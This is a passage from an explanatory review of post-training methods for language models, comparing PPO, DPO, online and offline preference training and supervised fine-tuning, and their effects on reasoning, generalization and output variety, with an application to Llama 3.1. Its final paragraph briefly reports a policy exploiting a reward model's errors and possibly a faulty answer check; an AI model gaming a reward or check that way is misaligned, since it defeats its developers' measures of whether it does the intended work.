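| Overall | +0.7 |

The PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step, which may explain their gains in reasoning. The choice of data made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the overall score after DPO ranged from 51.5 with one set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, to 61.0 with the synthetic dataset UltraFeedback. That 9.5-point range is more than ten times PPO's average lead.

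Ivison and colleagues found one of PPO's widest leads over DPO, 62.2 to 61.0, with UltraFeedback, the best of their five datasets. The models came closest with Anthropic's comparisons, where PPO led by only 0.1. These figures don't support a later review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which reconciles the two studies by saying that Ivison and colleagues showed DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. Xu and colleagues also used Anthropic's comparisons but found a clear preference for PPO, so the size of the gap may depend on whether GPT-4 judges the replies or benchmarks score them. The two studies also used different base models.

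Researchers disagree about what makes preference data good. Ivison and colleagues found that correctly identifying the better reply in each pair mattered more than the quality of the replies being compared. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's performance depended mainly on the quality of the chosen replies and less on that of the rejected ones.

### The value of new replies

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their replies come from, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) varied only the source of the replies. Every run used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), the relative of DPO that Apple also used. In the online runs, the current policy wrote the replies and a preference model picked the winners, while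 the offline runs used replies from a fixed dataset. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and most policies had 770 million parameters.

On all four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing methods by KL divergence weakens the second result but doesn't affect the comparison of peaks. The researchers also tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which makes the online advantage more convincing.

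Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. It had seen the same replies as the online policy but did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm, so the replies only have to come from roughly the current policy.
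- **Better replies.** They built an offline dataset from the replies of the finished online policies, which were very good. Training on it improved the starting model only slightly. Offline training worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model.
- **The loss.** They replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better reply in each pair, which amounts to rejection sampling with two samples. The online runs still usually won, but now the shuffled pairs worked about as well.
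- **Model size.** Larger policies narrowed the gap, but slowly.

The result for better replies complicates the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, because good replies helped little when they were unlike the model's own. The imitation result suggests that rejection sampling depends less than DPO on the order in which a policy sees its replies.

Repeating DPO on new replies labelled by a reward model brought it closer to PPO on some measures in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but did not make the two methods equivalent. On Anthropic's comparisons, an independent reward model gave the DPO policy an average score of 0.611, the repeated DPO policy 0.678 and the PPO policy 0.718, so the new replies closed about 60 percent of the gap. In a separate experiment on safety, four rounds of repeated DPO produced safe replies 99.9 percent of the time, within half a percentage point of PPO. But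 the repeated DPO model scored −2.96 for helpfulness and the PPO model 4.47, although both had started from the same supervised model. In programming, repeated DPO gave worse results than no further training.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why training on new replies helps, given that a reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it learned from and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that online and offline training reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum. To study why the results differ in practice, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both the online and offline runs.

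Swamy and colleagues found most support for the explanation that judging a reply is often easier than writing one. The comparisons may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging even if they are not enough to learn good writing directly. Online training then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple rule. If this is right, the advantage of online training should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they tested, such as that online training stays closer to the reference model.

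### Unfamiliar prompts and varied replies

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO, but not DPO. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. According to GPT-4, best-of-16 wrote better summaries than PPO, and PPO better ones than SFT, on both. All three did worse on news, by about the same amount. In a second experiment, on following instructions, PPO did best overall and also best handled unfamiliar instructions with several steps.

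A small check against human judges weakens the result for news. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO summary to the reference summary 24 percent of the time and the SFT summary to the reference 8 percent of the time. Human labellers preferred each to the reference 30 percent of the time. Twenty-five articles are too few to overturn the finding, but PPO's advantage on news may depend on the judge.

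Two more recent papers also question the wider belief that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised training only memorizes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once its training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better with a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of sampled replies. Neither repeats Kirk and colleagues' experiment, but both suggest that a poor result for SFT may be due to its data.

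Kirk and colleagues' best-known finding is that PPO produced less varied summaries than SFT. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the wording and the meaning varied. PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less than SFT's in both. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which the researchers took as evidence of mode collapse. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, but its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as SFT's, so the reward model alone can't have caused the similarity across posts. The researchers compared only PPO and SFT on summaries of the same post, so their results don't show what reduced the variety there.

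Raising the KL penalty made the summaries even less varied, contrary to Conjecture's suggestion that the penalty preserves variety. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction following, possibly because their measures suited short texts.

Later studies suggest that PPO is less exceptional. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible ways a model could continue at each step, in models from the project behind *RLHF Workflow*. On story writing, DPO reduced it from 2.35 to 2.17 and PPO reduced it to 2.19. The earlier SFT stage had reduced it more than either, and repeated DPO preserved more variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise found that the outputs of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were already very similar after SFT.

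The stage that reduces output variety the most differs from model to model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared "Think" and "Instruct" models that both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT and the Instruct models during DPO. The same RLVR method then increased the variety of meaning in the Think models on most tasks but reduced it further in the Instruct models. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that rewarding correct answers reduced variety on average, even on questions the model had not solved. The effect of RLVR probably depends on how much variety is left when it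 begins.

PPO's effect on variety also depends on the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a bonus for novelty and increased the variety of PPO's summaries by 18.3 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 14.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter one. Results can also depend on how variety is measured. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole replies differently.

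### Applying a finding about "RLHF" to another model

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF with PPO makes replies less varied. Meta did not use PPO for Llama 3.1, so the "RLHF" label on its model card is not evidence that Llama 3.1 has this problem. The finding applies to Llama 3.1 only if whatever reduced variety in the experiment was also part of Meta's training.

| Possible cause | Part of Llama 3.1's training? |
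|---|---|
| PPO's way of updating the policy | No |
| Favouring replies that a reward model scores highly | Yes, through rejection sampling |
| A bias towards typical replies in the preference data | Possibly, through both the reward model and DPO |

The inference fails if PPO's updates caused the loss of variety, but if the cause was the pressure towards high-scoring replies, rejection sampling could have the same effect. In the blue-sky example, two replies from the original model differ 62 percent of the time. If a model perfectly imitated the best of 10 samples, the smallest number Meta drew, its replies would differ about 5 percent of the time. The actual loss would be smaller, because Meta also trained on other data.

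*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) takes a version of OLMo 2 trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR and tries to detect the loss of variety "widely attributed to RLHF", for which it cites Kirk and colleagues. That model was not trained with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, but the paper gives a reason to expect a loss anyway: DPO learns the preference data's bias towards typical replies.

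Llama 3.1 therefore probably gives less varied replies to the same prompt than its base model does. The best evidence is that SFT and DPO both usually reduced variety in other models. There is less reason to expect Llama 3.1's replies to *different* prompts to become more alike, because best-of-16 did not have that effect in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, which did not test DPO. These studies are not enough to predict the size of the loss, since results differed even between two sizes of OLMo 2. Measuring it would require samples from Llama 3.1 before and after each stage, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* notes that Meta did not release the intermediate versions.

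The same reasoning can show where a finding does not apply. Gao and colleagues' curves show a policy exploiting a reward model's errors about what people prefer. They are a reason for caution about the general prompts in Apple's 2025 RLHF stage, but not about the maths prompts, which used answer checks instead of a reward model. A policy could still exploit a faulty answer check, but more human preference data would not fix that.
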